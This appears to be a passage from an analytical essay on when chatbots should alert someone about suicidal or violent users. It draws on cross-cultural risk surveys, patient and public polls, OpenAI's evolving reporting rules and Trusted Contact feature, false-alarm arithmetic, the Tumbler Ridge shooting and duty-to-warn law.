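*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) then surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries, again asking them to position a yellow car. In every country, the vast majority accepted a higher overall risk of collision to make the worst collisions less likely. The average weight participants gave to probability and severity hardly differed between countries. The conflict between what people approve of and what they want for themselves disappeared everywhere, and no country's participants gave cyclists more room than the cyclists' greater vulnerability would justify.

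"Global consensus" is a big claim for a survey of eight countries. The journal version appeared in November 2025, according to the University of Hohenheim's *Current affairs* (2025), and its title seems more modest. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) cites it as *An international survey on risk distribution preferences for autonomous vehicles*.

The finding also needn't conflict with *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review that concludes that no universally accepted moral framework can guide these cars. People can agree on where a car should drive without agreeing on why. One person may move the car to the right to minimize expected deaths, and another because they think five people have a stronger claim to safety than one.

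### Why the second method finds more agreement

Part of the contrast comes from how the two teams present their results. Awad and colleagues emphasize how countries differ in the strength of preferences they mostly share, whereas Krügel and Uhl emphasize the shared preference. The only question both teams studied is whether the number of people at risk should matter, and participants almost everywhere thought it should.

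The rest of the contrast probably has several causes. The most likely main cause seems to be that participants in the yellow-car task didn't know the age, sex, fitness or status of the people in the other vehicles, and many of the Moral Machine's clearest cultural differences concern these traits. It can't be the only one, because countries in the Moral Machine also differed in how much weight they put on the number of lives.

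Probabilities may matter too. Ryazanov and colleagues found that people judge a sacrifice differently when the danger is uncertain. Moving a car slightly to one side also doesn't single anyone out to die. The effect of uncertainty is hard to separate from that of lower stakes. A collision in the yellow-car task is as deadly as one in the Moral Machine, but it almost certainly won't happen, so participants may not have felt strongly enough to disagree.

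The response format also affects how much disagreement a study finds. If two people are almost indifferent between two groups but lean in opposite directions, their answers will look opposed in a forced choice and nearly identical on a slider.

At the other extreme, a slider can hide large disagreements. Suppose that each step to the right halves the chance of hitting the full car and doubles the chance of hitting the other. Someone who thinks that hitting the full car is w times as bad does best to stop when hitting the other car is w times as likely, which happens after s steps, where

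4^s = w

If Daniel thinks hitting the full car is 9 times as bad, the same ratio he uses for a missed danger, he moves the yellow car about 1.6 steps. If Ruth thinks it is 99 times as bad, she moves the car about 3.3 steps, which is only about twice as far even though her ratio is 11 times his. The German survey described the probability of a collision as growing exponentially away from the middle, so it probably compressed differences in people's values similarly. The eight-country study averaged well over a thousand people per country, enough to detect small differences in position, but a small difference in position can reflect a large difference in values.

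The task also fixes the total space and lets people choose only how to divide it, but drivers in different countries may disagree about how much space is enough. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) modeled the safety margins of drivers in China and the United States, measured by the seconds left before two vehicles would collide. A model transferred directly from one country to the other had a typical error of 5.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for a model adapted to local driving. Roads and traffic also differ between the two countries, so the gap doesn't reflect values alone. Still, even if everyone approved of how a car divided risk, it could seem reckless in one country and timid in the other. *Cross-Cultural Expectations from Self-Driving Cars* found clear differences in what people in the United States, Germany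 and Panama expected of such cars, though it surveyed only 157 people.

A first test could use the data that Awad and colleagues have published. A researcher could take the same eight countries, keep only the scenarios about the number of lives, and calculate how much of the variation in people's answers is due to their country. Doing the same calculation for the yellow-car task would put both studies on a common scale. If country explains equally little in both, the apparent conflict comes mostly from personal traits and from how the teams reported their results.

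If a difference remains, a new experiment could show people in each country the same two cars and the same two possible positions, and vary one thing at a time: whether participants learn the ages of the people in the cars, whether a collision is certain or very unlikely, and whether they answer with a forced choice or a slider. If countries diverge only when ages are given, personal traits are the cause. If they diverge whenever a collision is certain, the cause is either the missing probabilities or the higher stakes, and a further version in which a certain collision causes only bruises could separate the two. If country differences appear in the forced choices but not on the slider, the slider is failing to detect them.

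### From traffic to private messages

The yellow-car result carries over to the alert case in one respect. A chatbot designed only to minimize mistakes would alert when danger was more likely than not, a threshold of 50 percent, which is equivalent to driving in the middle. People in eight countries accepted more collisions to have fewer terrible ones, and by the same reasoning they might accept many false alarms to avoid a missed suicide. But Ruth and Daniel both already accept that tradeoff, and the task is poorly suited to settling their disagreement because it barely separates a ratio of 9 from a ratio of 99.

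The yellow-car task also compares deaths with deaths, whereas an alert reveals a secret for a chance of preventing a death. People who agree about how bad deaths are may disagree about how bad it is to reveal a secret. The two cases also differ in consent. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* argues that a road user's exposure to risk should depend partly on whether they consented to it. Nearly everyone who travels by road both imposes risks and bears them, but a chatbot user who confides in private may never have agreed that anyone else could find out.

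The Moral Machine results apply even less to chatbots. Players could save some people only by letting others die, but a chatbot that alerts sooner about a teenager doesn't endanger a 60-year-old. A country's weak preference for sparing the young in a crash is therefore little evidence of whether its people would want extra protection for teenagers who talk to a chatbot.

People from different cultures agree about danger on the road but not about surveillance there. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) surveyed about 600 people in China, Europe and the United States on how risky they considered three kinds of traffic surveillance. For two of the three, Chinese participants saw much less risk than Europeans and Americans, by 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations. At the upper end of that range, the average Chinese participant would see less risk than roughly 87 percent of Europeans. Europeans and Americans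 didn't differ significantly.

No comparable cross-national experiment has measured when people think a machine should report that someone may be suicidal. Such a survey would need to specify who responds to the alert, because that varies by country and would affect people's answers.

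## What patients, people at risk and the public say about monitoring

In several smaller studies, nearly all American, participants gave their views on whether a system may use private information to detect danger and what it should do next. Some of these studies included people who have been suicidal. They seem less keen on a handoff to someone else than people who haven't, although the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

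### People who confide in chatbots

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves in the past year, and 71 percent were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

Participants imagined someone telling a chatbot, "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it." They ranked six replies from most appropriate (1) to least appropriate (6). Three replies offer crisis resources or a human: show resources at once, acknowledge the user and then show resources, or connect the user to a human at once. The other three continue the conversation: ask a few safety questions and then tailor the help, ask what help the user wants and stay present, or keep talking and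 give resources only if the user asks or is in clear, immediate danger.

The researchers turned each ranking into a score:

score = average rank of the conversational replies − average rank of the resource and handoff replies

Because 1 is the best rank, a positive score means a preference for resources and handoff. Scores can range from −3 to 3, and 0 means no preference. The average ranks in the table follow from the scores.

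| Participants | Score | Average rank of resources and handoff | Average rank of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 | 2.85 | 4.15 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 | 3.47 | 3.54 |

On average, the people at highest risk were indifferent to resources and handoff, not opposed to them. Varadarajan and colleagues describe this as a declining preference for escalation. That description goes too far, because two of the three replies in the resources-and-handoff group only display crisis resources, and someone tired of hotline numbers might still welcome a counselor.

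Participants disagreed about connecting the user to a human at once, the only reply that brings in another person. Of the sample, 21.8 percent ranked it first and 24.8 percent ranked it last, compared with about 17 percent each if rankings were random. The study breaks down only the combined score by risk, so it's unclear whether the people at highest risk were the ones who ranked this reply last. None of the six replies involves telling a relative or calling the police without the user's agreement, so even this study only partly addresses the alert case.

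The reasons people gave for confiding in a chatbot help explain why they might not want an alert. The most common, given by 62 percent, was not wanting to burden or worry another person, and a message to a relative would cause that worry. Fifty-three percent feared judgment or misunderstanding, and 21 percent feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant's husband had Alzheimer's, and nobody else could watch him if the participant went into the hospital.

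Sixteen percent of participants used a chatbot as their only support, and 70 percent of that group had been suicidal in the past year. That is only about 33 people, but they have the most to lose if a reporting policy scares them away from chatbots.

Participants did want a chatbot to notice when they were in crisis, rating this 4.16 out of 5 for importance, but they rated openness about the limits of privacy slightly higher, at 4.34. Young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* were also torn. They wanted to rely on themselves with the help of digital tools, but feared that a tool with no human behind it would leave them lonelier. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) found that people in crisis turned to chatbots even when human help was available, and recommends that chatbots help people connect with others.

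Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants whose chatbots more often suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. They detected no link between suggestions of professional or crisis support and contacting anyone. The first finding is only a correlation, and people with good friends may mention them more, which would prompt the chatbot to suggest them.

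### Patients whom an algorithm might flag

Some American health systems already use medical records to predict who will attempt suicide. For *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 62 patients from three of these systems. All had recently reported suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide, or an algorithm had flagged them. At first, 42 reacted positively to the idea of such algorithms, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were against it. Fifty found it acceptable for the health system to contact patients at risk, and most wanted to hear from a therapist they already knew.

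The patients had two main fears, each shared by 13 people, and only one person had both. Some worried that raising the subject could make a patient suicidal. They were probably mistaken, since a review cited in the study found that asking about suicide doesn't increase suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. Others feared forced treatment or legal trouble. Some of them had already gone through involuntary hospitalization or a police visit, and one patient's first thought was "what are you going to do to me?" This second fear is much harder to call mistaken, because hospitalization seems to have harmed the judgment-call patients in Allegheny County.

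At the two sites where the algorithm was running, clinicians didn't tell patients about it, so patients were judging what looked like an ordinary question from a therapist or a friendly call from a case manager. A chatbot user who got a call minutes after sending a bleak message would know that the message had prompted it.

Areán, Pratap and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories*, asked people who had attempted suicide about a more intrusive form of monitoring, which would use their internet searches to detect danger. Of the 59 who answered, 40 (68 percent) thought this could be useful, 34 (58 percent) worried about accuracy and 19 (32 percent) worried about privacy. These figures count people who raised each theme in an interview, so those who didn't mention privacy may still have worried about it. When the researchers asked for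 the search histories, 26 of the 62 participants handed them over, 15 refused and most of the rest had technical problems.

Participants' worry about accuracy was largely about what response the monitoring would trigger. One had no objection as long as a SWAT team didn't turn up at the door. More than half favored a direct link to a crisis counselor (57 percent) or to friends or family (55 percent), while fewer favored a hotline number alone. Of the 33 who remembered seeing Google's link to a suicide hotline, one had acted on it. These results support the suspicion that many people at risk dislike being given a phone number more than being put in touch with a person, though Areán and colleagues warn that people may answer differently in an actual crisis.

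In *Acceptability of linking individual credit, financial, and public records data*, Penfold, Yoo and colleagues (2024) ran a discrete choice experiment with a group at lower average risk, members of a health plan in the northwestern United States. They asked about adding records of events such as bankruptcy, arrest and divorce to medical data to predict suicide attempts. About 65 percent of members were willing to have these records added, and 35 percent wanted the system to use only health data. Trust in the health plan to protect the data was by far the best predictor of which group members were in.

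Both groups least liked programs that would notify an emergency contact as well as the doctor. By the logit formula, 82 percent of the time the private group would choose a program that notifies only the patient over one that notifies both the doctor and the emergency contact. The willing group would choose notifying the doctor alone over notifying both 56 percent of the time. Even people who would share their credit history to prevent suicides would therefore slightly prefer not to involve their family, which counts against assuming that a relative is the gentlest person to alert.

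One result seems to contradict the chatbot survey. Experience of a suicide attempt, whether their own or someone else's, was more common in the willing group (49 percent) than in the private group (37 percent). But dropouts could have produced this difference. In the private group, 68 of 258 people left a question about trust blank, while nobody in the willing group did. If the same 68 also skipped the question about suicide attempts, the private group's figure becomes 95 out of 190, or 50 percent, which is about the same as the willing group's. Fewer than one in ten of the invited members took part, which also weakens the result.

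### People who got the call

People's opinions about hypothetical alerts may change after they trigger a real one. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) examines Sona, a mental health chatbot backed by clinicians who contact users after signs of suicidal thoughts. The researchers work for a digital health company, so they have a stake in the result. In the second phase, 172 of 650 users triggered an alert within 30 days, through a questionnaire or a conversation. Clinicians reached 73 of them.

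Seven users who had triggered an alert gave interviews. They appreciated the contact, and one said it was good to feel that people were concerned. They were also surprised, including some who remembered the app's warning that a clinician might call. One was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who phoned unexpectedly. Another said they weren't in crisis and had only been talking about their history.

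The seven people who agreed to an hour's interview were probably among the happier users. But their surprise still suggests that an on-screen warning doesn't amount to much consent if users don't believe it.

Of the 99 users whom clinicians never reached, 55 talked to the chatbot again after the day of their first alert. This is some evidence about deterrence, which is d in the alert threshold. The attempted contact didn't drive most of these users away, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many it did. Users may also have stayed but become more guarded, a possibility Laura Reiley raised about her daughter.

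### The public

The Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) includes a poll of 4,005 Canadians from March 2026. The poll came a month after the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose suspect had used ChatGPT. Thirty-two percent thought the law should require AI companies to report users who discuss even potentially illegal activity. Another 45 percent would require a report only if the activity is illegal, 9 percent wouldn't require one at all, and the rest were unsure. Support for the broadest requirement ranged from 17 percent of men under 35 to 46 percent of women aged 55 and over.

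Respondents may have taken "potentially illegal" and "illegal" to mean different kinds of conduct rather than different probabilities, so the two terms may not correspond to low and high alert thresholds. The question also followed a massacre, so it was about protecting other people. Suicide isn't a crime in Canada, and someone who wants the police to hear about a planned shooting may not want them to hear about a suicidal user.

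The Logic (2026), a Canadian news outlet, found that 77 percent of the subscribers who answered its survey would require chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence. Nearly all of them had reservations about trusting these companies with their privacy. Subscribers to one outlet don't represent Canada, but their answers contrast with the health plan study, in which people who distrusted the institution mostly refused to share their data. Perhaps people accept monitoring by a company they distrust when the data are someone else's and the danger is to everyone.

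DOAR (2026), a consultancy that advises lawyers on litigation, asked 1,010 Americans eligible for jury duty about chatbots and suicide. More than three-quarters supported safeguards such as blocking talk of suicide methods, giving out hotline numbers or passing worrying conversations to human reviewers. Unfortunately, the published summary groups these safeguards together, even though human review reduces privacy and giving out a hotline number does not.

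Public opinion about chatbots and mental health comes mostly from people who haven't used AI for therapy. In a YouGov poll from spring 2026, 6 percent of Americans said they had. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that Americans on balance think chatbots do more harm than good to people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress. Yet 75 percent of the users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues said their conversations were often or very often helpful. Both sets of opinions are skewed, because the public hears mostly about the disasters and a survey of users can't include anyone who died.

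None of these polls or studies measures how the public's views differ from those of people at risk. The polls are mainly about violence and legal duties, while the patient studies are about care. Varadarajan and colleagues put one question to people at different levels of risk, but even their lowest-risk participants had mental health problems.

All of these samples are also American or Canadian. Varadarajan and colleagues cite a study of young Chinese adults who confide in chatbots, but as evidence of the appeal of confiding without social obligations, not of views on alerts. The Chinese answers about pandemic apps concerned infections, so it would be rash to use them to fill the gap. An alert to the police would be far more serious in a country that punishes attempted suicide than it is in Canada.

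### Whose preference should count

Suppose a woman at high risk wants a chatbot to keep talking to her and tell nobody, while her mother and most voters want it to alert someone.

The first reason to follow her wishes is that she will live with the consequences of an alert. She also knows things the others don't, such as whether her father is violent or what happened the last time the police came. Voters will rarely be the subject of an alert, so they can support alerts with little risk to themselves.

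Her mother can reply that a death would affect the family too, and that her daughter may be wrong about other people. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and how good the helpers would feel afterwards. According to a leading theory of suicide, believing that one is a burden contributes to the wish to die, so the most common reason for avoiding people could be part of the danger. But not wanting to worry a friend is also an ordinary motive. Varadarajan and colleagues caution that their question doesn't measure the belief that the theory describes, and that the experiments don't show such worries are mistaken in a crisis or an unsafe relationship.

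Others argue that a crisis distorts judgment, so what someone wants during one shouldn't decide the matter. Because suicidal thoughts often pass and death is permanent, they might later be grateful for help they first refused. In the second phase of the Sona study, 83 people who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm answered the same question 30 days later, and 45 of them reported none.

This is a good argument about a person in the middle of a crisis, but it doesn't justify dismissing the surveys. Varadarajan and colleagues' participants were answering questions about an imaginary user. Many had been in serious distress that month, but most were presumably not in crisis as they answered. If someone who is not in crisis concludes from experience that a stranger's call would make the next one worse, it's hard to dismiss that as a symptom. Distortion can also affect some beliefs and not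 others. The woman may be wrong that her death would be no loss and right about her father. And if refusing help is taken as proof of impaired judgment, no refusal could ever be accepted as sound.

The surveys are biased because they include only people who survived, some of whom found that talking to a chatbot was enough. No one can ask Sophie Rottenberg, who died, whether she would now want someone to have told her parents. This bias should worry anyone who uses the surveys to argue for less intervention.

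One Sona user's case shows how hard the dispute is to settle even afterwards. The user told a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans but declined to make a safety plan. The clinician could not reach the user's emergency contact and called the county crisis service, which sent the police. The user denied any intent to die and did not go to the hospital. A defender of autonomy could call the police visit needless, while a defender of intervention could say that people often deny suicidal intent to police at their door. The clinician's decision still looks right, because a stated plan makes the danger far more probable than in a conversation where the estimated risk is 4 percent.

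Researchers who monitor volunteers at risk of suicide try to address consent before a crisis. In the *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, 24 experts, including people with lived experience, agreed on elements of informed consent and how to respond as a participant's risk rises. Consent given in advance answers much of the worry that a crisis could distort people's judgment, provided they believe what they are told about the monitoring.

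Part of the dispute also goes away if what people at risk say counts as evidence and not only as a vote. Suppose Ruth reads interviews like these and concludes that a false alarm is five times as bad as she had assumed. Her threshold rises from 1 percent to 5/(99 + 5), or about 4.8 percent, so she no longer alerts when the risk is 4 percent. She has learned what an alert does to people without deferring to anyone, and those who have been through one know more about that than voters in a poll do.

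People who are not at risk also have something to say about false alarms. Most alerts at 4 percent concern people in no danger, like the Sona user who was only talking about the past.

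## How deployed chatbots decide whom to alert

Companies that run chatbots have to choose an alert threshold before the public and people at risk agree on one. OpenAI has described its choices in posts since August 2025. It treats danger to the user and danger to other people very differently, and it has become more willing to alert someone in both cases.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the company's rules as of August 2025. When automated systems detected a user planning to harm someone else, a small team of reviewers read the conversation and could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. When a user was suicidal, ChatGPT suggested a crisis line, but OpenAI did not refer the case to the police because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely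 private.

OpenAI therefore overrode privacy to protect other people but not to protect the user. One argument for this difference is that a user may accept a risk to their own life but can't accept one on a stranger's behalf. Another is that police are better at stopping an attack than at helping someone in despair. The only reason OpenAI gave was privacy, which is the weakest of the three because a conversation about killing someone else is just as private.

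Three weeks later, Altman announced a stricter rule for teenagers. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. OpenAI would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, treat doubtful cases as under 18, and sometimes ask for identification. Altman acknowledged that checking identification reduces adults' privacy somewhat but called the tradeoff worthwhile. The age estimate adds another source of error, because an adult mistaken for a teenager could fall under the teenage rule.

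By February 2026, OpenAI had also relaxed its standard for telling the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that a case could now qualify even if the user hadn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI's wording also became firmer between August 2025, when it said that it "may" refer imminent threats, and April 2026, when *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

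OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the biggest change for suicidal adults, a feature introduced in May 2026. An adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact. Trained reviewers then read the exchange, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, ChatGPT tells the contact in a short message that self-harm came up and encourages them to check in. The message links to expert guidance but includes no details or transcript of the exchange.

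| Who is in danger | Whom OpenAI may tell | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| An adult user | A contact the user has named | Reviewers find a possible serious safety concern |
| A user under 18 | Parents, or the authorities if OpenAI can't reach the parents and harm is imminent | OpenAI detects suicidal thoughts or acute distress |
| Someone else | The police | Reviewers find an imminent and credible risk |

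Trusted Contact fits the theory of contextual integrity well, because the user chooses who will learn about a crisis and that person learns very little. But the message is so short that a contact, such as the user's mother, can't tell a 4 percent risk from a 90 percent one.

The feature also relies on users to choose a contact, even those who don't want to burden anyone with worry about them. Users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI mentions no delay before the removal takes effect. Someone who sees the warning in a crisis might therefore be able to cancel the arrangement they made when they were well, which would put their choice during the crisis ahead of their earlier one.

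Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 percent of weekly users show signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania. That would be 630,000 of 900 million users. Some of them may be in serious danger without ever mentioning self-harm, for example if they believe they can drive for days without sleep.

Less is public about other companies' rules. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) reports that Anthropic voluntarily took two conversations with its chatbot Claude to the police within six weeks. In one, a user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either decision. According to KERA News' *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), Google responded to a lawsuit over a user's suicide by saying that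 its Gemini chatbot had referred him to a crisis hotline.

### False alarms among 100,000 users

OpenAI has people check every Trusted Contact alert before it goes out. Some arithmetic shows why it needs them. Assume that

- of 100,000 users, 150 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 percent;
- an automated detector is right about 99 percent of the people who show these signs and 99 percent of the people who don't. This is an invented figure, and probably a generous one.

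The detector then produces

150 × 0.99 ≈ 149 true alerts

99,850 × 0.01 ≈ 999 false alerts

The detector is right 99 percent of the time, but only 13 percent of its alerts are true. People without signs outnumber people with signs by more than 600 to 1, so a small error rate in the larger group produces most of the alerts.

Across ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, the same detector would flag about 10.3 million people a week, 9 million of them wrongly. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 21,500 full-time reviewers. Trusted Contact needs far fewer because it covers only people who have named a contact. Covering everyone would require either a huge staff or a detector that ignored weaker signs and so missed more people.

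Reviewers can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose they dismiss 95 percent of the false alerts and 10 percent of the true ones. About 134 true alerts and 50 false ones would then go out, so 73 percent would be true. But no alert would go out about 15 more people who showed signs, and strangers would read the conversations of 999 people who showed none. The threshold formula should include that intrusion too, since it happens even when nobody sends an alert.

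Not everyone who shows explicit signs of suicide risk will attempt suicide. Suppose that one in 50 people who show these signs would attempt suicide in the next month without help. Only three of the detector's 1,147 alerts would then concern someone about to make an attempt. The probability that an alert concerns someone in danger would be 13 percent if "danger" means showing explicit signs, and 0.26 percent if it means being about to attempt suicide. The 150 people who show explicit signs don't include those who attempt suicide without ever telling the chatbot.

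Planned killings are much rarer, so a larger share of alerts would be false. If 90 of the 900 million users were planning to kill someone, the same detector would find 89 of them and wrongly flag 9 million people. Only about one alert in 100,000 would be correct.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

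An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025, and OpenAI's reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Next Web (2026) reports that some of them recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leadership decided against it. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy and told nobody.

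The people deciding in June didn't know whether the user meant any of it, or what the police would do with a report. Their rule was to refer a case only if they found credible and imminent planning, and O'Leary wrote that they hadn't found it. A ban was the obvious compromise, but it's a poor response to real danger because it only stops someone from using a product and does nothing to protect the people around them.

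Requiring an attack to be "imminent" may have been much of the problem. Imminence combines how likely an attack is with how soon it will come, but the expected value of a report depends mainly on how likely the attack is, how bad it would be and whether the police could stop it. The killings came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who judged in June that no attack was imminent could have been right. Imminence matters when police have to force their way into a home immediately, but a report made months ahead gives them time for a quieter visit.

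After Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives, O'Leary wrote on February 26 that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds for detecting potential violence. According to the letter, OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago," which may have been before the killings. If so, rechecking old cases under the new criteria might have identified this one in time, but the letter doesn't mention a recheck.

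Altman apologized to the town in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient."

On September 21, the province sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* lists the claims as negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product. The province wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order to prevent a repeat. Weichel (2026) reported that month, in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, that OpenAI had already filed dozens of motions to dismiss the separate lawsuits by victims and their families. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police.

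In a Florida case from the same year, by contrast, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May, and officers checked that the woman was safe and arrested him. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included stalking and threats to kill, and got eight years of supervision instead of prison (Super Express, *25-latek planował zabójstwo byłej partnerki. Jego rozmowy z ChatGPT trafiły do FBI*, "25-year-old planned to kill his former partner; his ChatGPT conversations reached the FBI").

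That referral looks justified, because he had also been harassing the woman directly and sending her pictures of guns. But nobody knows whether it prevented a murder, and his lawyer said he didn't own a gun. He had named a victim and a deadline, so his case was much easier to judge than one without either.

### Judging the decision afterwards

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Anyone reading about the June discussion today knows which account it concerned and what happened next, but the reviewers saw one worrying account among many.

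The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, concedes that, in hindsight, a report would have been better. He argues that we should judge OpenAI by its process and by whether it followed that process. This standard is fair to the reviewers but too easy on the company, which wrote the rule they followed. A company that set its threshold for reporting at near certainty could follow its process and never report anyone.

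A fairer test is to consider what would have happened if OpenAI had reported every account that looked like this one in June 2025. Suppose that one such account in 1,000 leads to an attack that kills eight people, and that a police visit prevents one attack in four. Each report saves 0.002 lives on average, so it takes 500 reports to save one life. If one account in 100 leads to an attack, it takes 50 reports. Most people would probably accept 50 police visits to save a life, but many would hesitate at 500, at least if some of the visits went badly. OpenAI is best placed to estimate the real numbers, but it hasn't published them.

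The employees made their recommendation before anyone died, so hindsight doesn't explain it. How much weight it deserves depends on how often staff recommended reports that would have been false alarms. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a later Wall Street Journal story, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, staff pushed for more, and the company's lawyers argued for privacy. Employees who generally want more referrals will sometimes be right about a particular case. Still, when several people who have read a conversation think the police should know about it, their view is evidence about the danger, and any rule for deciding whether to report should give it some weight.

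### A duty to warn

Therapists in many American states have a legal duty to warn or protect people whom their patients threaten, and some people would like to extend this duty to chatbot companies. It comes from a California case. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

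The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police. The court accepted that confidentiality matters in therapy but held that therapists must breach it when disclosure is necessary to avert danger to others. A later California statute limited therapists' liability to cases involving serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

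There's a good case for applying a similar duty to chatbot companies. The company may be the only one who knows about the danger. It already scans conversations and has staff read the worrying ones, so a duty to report would add less intrusion than if it read nothing. Without legal liability, a company also has more to lose from reporting too many people, which drives away users, than from a death it could have prevented.

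The analogy with therapists has limits. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what they meant and is trained to judge the answer. A reviewer at OpenAI has to judge text from someone they haven't met, who might be a novelist writing fiction. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases, which reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it.

A Tarasoff rule might not have changed anything in June 2025 either. If the conversations didn't identify a victim, California's version of the duty wouldn't have applied. The legal scholar Emily Laidlaw, quoted in the Lethbridge Herald (2026), said a legal standard for reporting probably wouldn't differ much from the policy OpenAI says it had. Supporters of a duty to warn are therefore mostly arguing for a lower reporting threshold, and they need to specify what it should be.

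The history of the rule also counts against British Columbia's claim that one phone call could have prevented the killings. The police already knew about Tarasoff's killer and had let him go. A call might well have helped in Tumbler Ridge, and it would have taken little effort. But a duty that only requires the company to call the police doesn't cover how they respond.

### Surveillance, bias and silence

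Geist's main objection to a duty to report is that it would encourage companies to monitor more, since they can only report what they monitor. He thinks the same logic would apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online. If the standard for reporting were too low, people could face police investigations over things they wrote in private.

Supporters can point out that technology companies already report users for child sexual exploitation on a large scale. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for such cases between January and June 2026. This precedent shows that private conversations aren't off limits, but it is weaker than it looks because software can recognize many abuse images by matching them to known files. Threats can't be matched this way, so someone has to decide whether the writer meant them.

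False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3 percent of a group that makes up a tenth of users, perhaps because its members write in a dialect the system handles badly, but only 1 percent of everyone else. The group would account for a quarter of all false alarms. If police also treat its members more roughly, each alarm does them more harm. A single accuracy figure would show neither the uneven error rates nor the difference in harm.

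Fear of a report could also stop people with suicidal or violent thoughts from seeking help, as it does with human clinicians. People frightened by their own violent thoughts should talk to somebody, but a reporting rule gives them a reason not to. A determined attacker can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company reviews the conversations. The people a duty to report deters may therefore be less dangerous, on average, than the people it is meant to catch.

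These objections are strongest against a low alert threshold that covers every user. They are much weaker against reporting a user who names a victim and a date, which few critics seem to oppose. The objections are also a reason to treat suicide and violence differently. When the danger is to the user, the person who bears a false alarm is also the person an alert might help, so deterring them from talking defeats much of the purpose of alerts.

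### What the laws require

Most of the new laws concern what a chatbot says to a user in crisis and leave the company to decide whether to tell anyone else. California's Companion Chatbots Act took effect in January 2026. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research center, says the act requires safety protocols, age verification and crisis referrals for minors, and lets families sue. Texas has banned AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence.

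The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in American states that year. KERA News reports that the bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely follow California's law. It also reports that technology companies have had heavy input into many of the state bills, and that some of those enacted exempt most popular chatbots. A user's protection could therefore depend as much on which chatbot they use as on where they live.

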